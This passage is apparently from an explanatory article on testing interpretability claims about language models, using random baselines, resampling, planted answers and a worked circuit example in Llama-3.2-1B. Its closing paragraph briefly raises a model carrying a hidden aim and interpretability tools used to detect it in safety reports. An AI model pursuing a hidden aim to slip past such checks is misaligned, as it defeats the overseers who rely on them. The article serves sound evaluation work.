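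Another experiment fine-tuned only the 30% of the model that each method considered most important. Across 16 combinations of method and model, this was no better on average than fine-tuning a random 30%. Restricting the update did protect the model's general language ability, but updating any other 30% would have protected it too. Without the random comparison, the methods would have looked successful.

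Most of the work in this test is collecting enough labelled cases. If the new tool alone is right on 10% of cases and the simple tool alone is right on 5%, a study needs about 470 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the new tool does better, that doesn't show that its explanations are true, so a team that makes claims about the model also needs to run the earlier tests.

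### An example with a one-billion-parameter model

Suppose a team reports that 60 connections in Llama-3.2-1B are enough to make it choose the right name in the indirect-object task. The model has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 386,713 connections under the counting method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small. The circuit would contain fewer than one in 6,000 of Llama's connections.

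The team decides to run the model on contrasting prompts, restore the original signals on the 60 connections, and count how often the model gives the same answer as on the original prompt. It requires a match rate of at least 90% on new prompts. The limits in the table are illustrative, except for the overlap threshold of 0.8, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

| Test | What the team runs | Result that stops the claim |
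|---|---|---|
| Check the task | The full model on 1,000 prompts | The model chooses the right name less than 90% of the time |
| Null baseline | 99 random circuits with 60 connections from the same layers | At least five do as well as the real circuit |
| Planted answer | The same search on a copy of the model, fine-tuned to follow one inserted word and ignore another | The search misses the word that matters or favours the decoy |
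| Exact scores | Patching of the 60 connections, the next 60 in the ranking and 300 random others, on 100 prompt pairs | Exact scores would replace more than six of the 60, or the random group contains a strong connection |
| Resampling | 100 searches on resampled prompts | Average overlap is below 0.8 |
| Other settings | 24 combinations of estimator, ablation and aggregation | The circuit reaches 90% only under the original settings |
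| Intervention | The planned experiment on 500 new prompts, with 60 matched connections as a control | Agreement is below 90%, or the control does nearly as well |
| Simple alternative | The 60 connections whose signals differ most between the two prompts | They do as well as the circuit |

The exact scores need about 84,000 runs of the model, compared with 77 million to score all connections. Seth and colleagues took 140 seconds for one search in this model, although they scored whole components rather than connections. If a search over connections takes as long, 100 resamples will take just under four hours, which is feasible for most teams.

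Published evidence suggests that the resampling test would often stop such a claim. Méloux and colleagues measured six average overlaps on resampled prompts for Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The highest was 0.69, so none reached 0.8. Some of these circuits would probably have failed for inaccuracy as well. But the circuits for the later-year task were fairly accurate and still unstable, so a team that measured only accuracy would have had little reason to doubt which connections belonged in them.

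Seth and colleagues report an overlap of 0.83 for the same model on the indirect-object task, which appears to contradict the 0.39 from Méloux and colleagues. But the circuits in Seth and colleagues' study contained 371 of the model's 528 components. When they set the other components' outputs to zero, the circuit recovered only 35% of the normal preference for the right name.

After failing the resampling test, the team could still find the connections that appear in at least 95 of the 100 circuits and claim only that these are consistently important. This smaller set may no longer be enough to do the task, so it would need its own test on new prompts. The team could also publish all 100 circuits, since Méloux and colleagues regard such a set as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits.

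### What a report should state

Readers can judge these tests only if the team reports its choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score input features, though they say it is not an agreed standard. They exclude circuits from its scope, but most of the items also apply to circuits. The right-hand column shows those items adapted to the 60-connection example.

| Item in the checklist | What the circuit team would report |
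|---|---|
| Model and explained output | The exact model, the prompts, and the score for the right name minus the wrong one |
| Features and display | Whether the units are connections or whole components, and whether scores keep their signs |
| Baseline | The contrasting prompts and how the team wrote them |
| Meaning of "absent" | The values that replace the original signals |
| Path or sampling method | The number of integration steps and prompts |
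| Mathematical properties | Whether the scores add up to the total effect |
| Approximation and randomness | The difference from exact scores, the random seeds and the variation between resamples |
| Sanity checks | The results for random circuits |
| Faithfulness and stability, at least one measure of each | Agreement on new prompts, with the model's errors counted separately, and average overlap alongside chance overlap |
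| Known failures | Saturated heads, and heads that can replace one another |

The checklist makes an analysis reproducible and shows readers where it might fail, but it doesn't set a passing score, so a study can complete every item and still be wrong. It also covers the base method more fully than the tools built on it. A report on a whole pipeline should add the rule that turned scores into groups or circuits, the source of any labels, the detection and false-alarm rates on planted answers, and how the pipeline compared with a simple alternative. It should list the configurations that failed as well as the one that worked.

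These additions are especially important when a developer uses interpretability as evidence in a safety report, because outside readers usually can't run the tests themselves. If the tool found no sign of a hidden aim, readers especially need to know its detection rate. They also need to know whether the developer finalized the settings before looking at the results.
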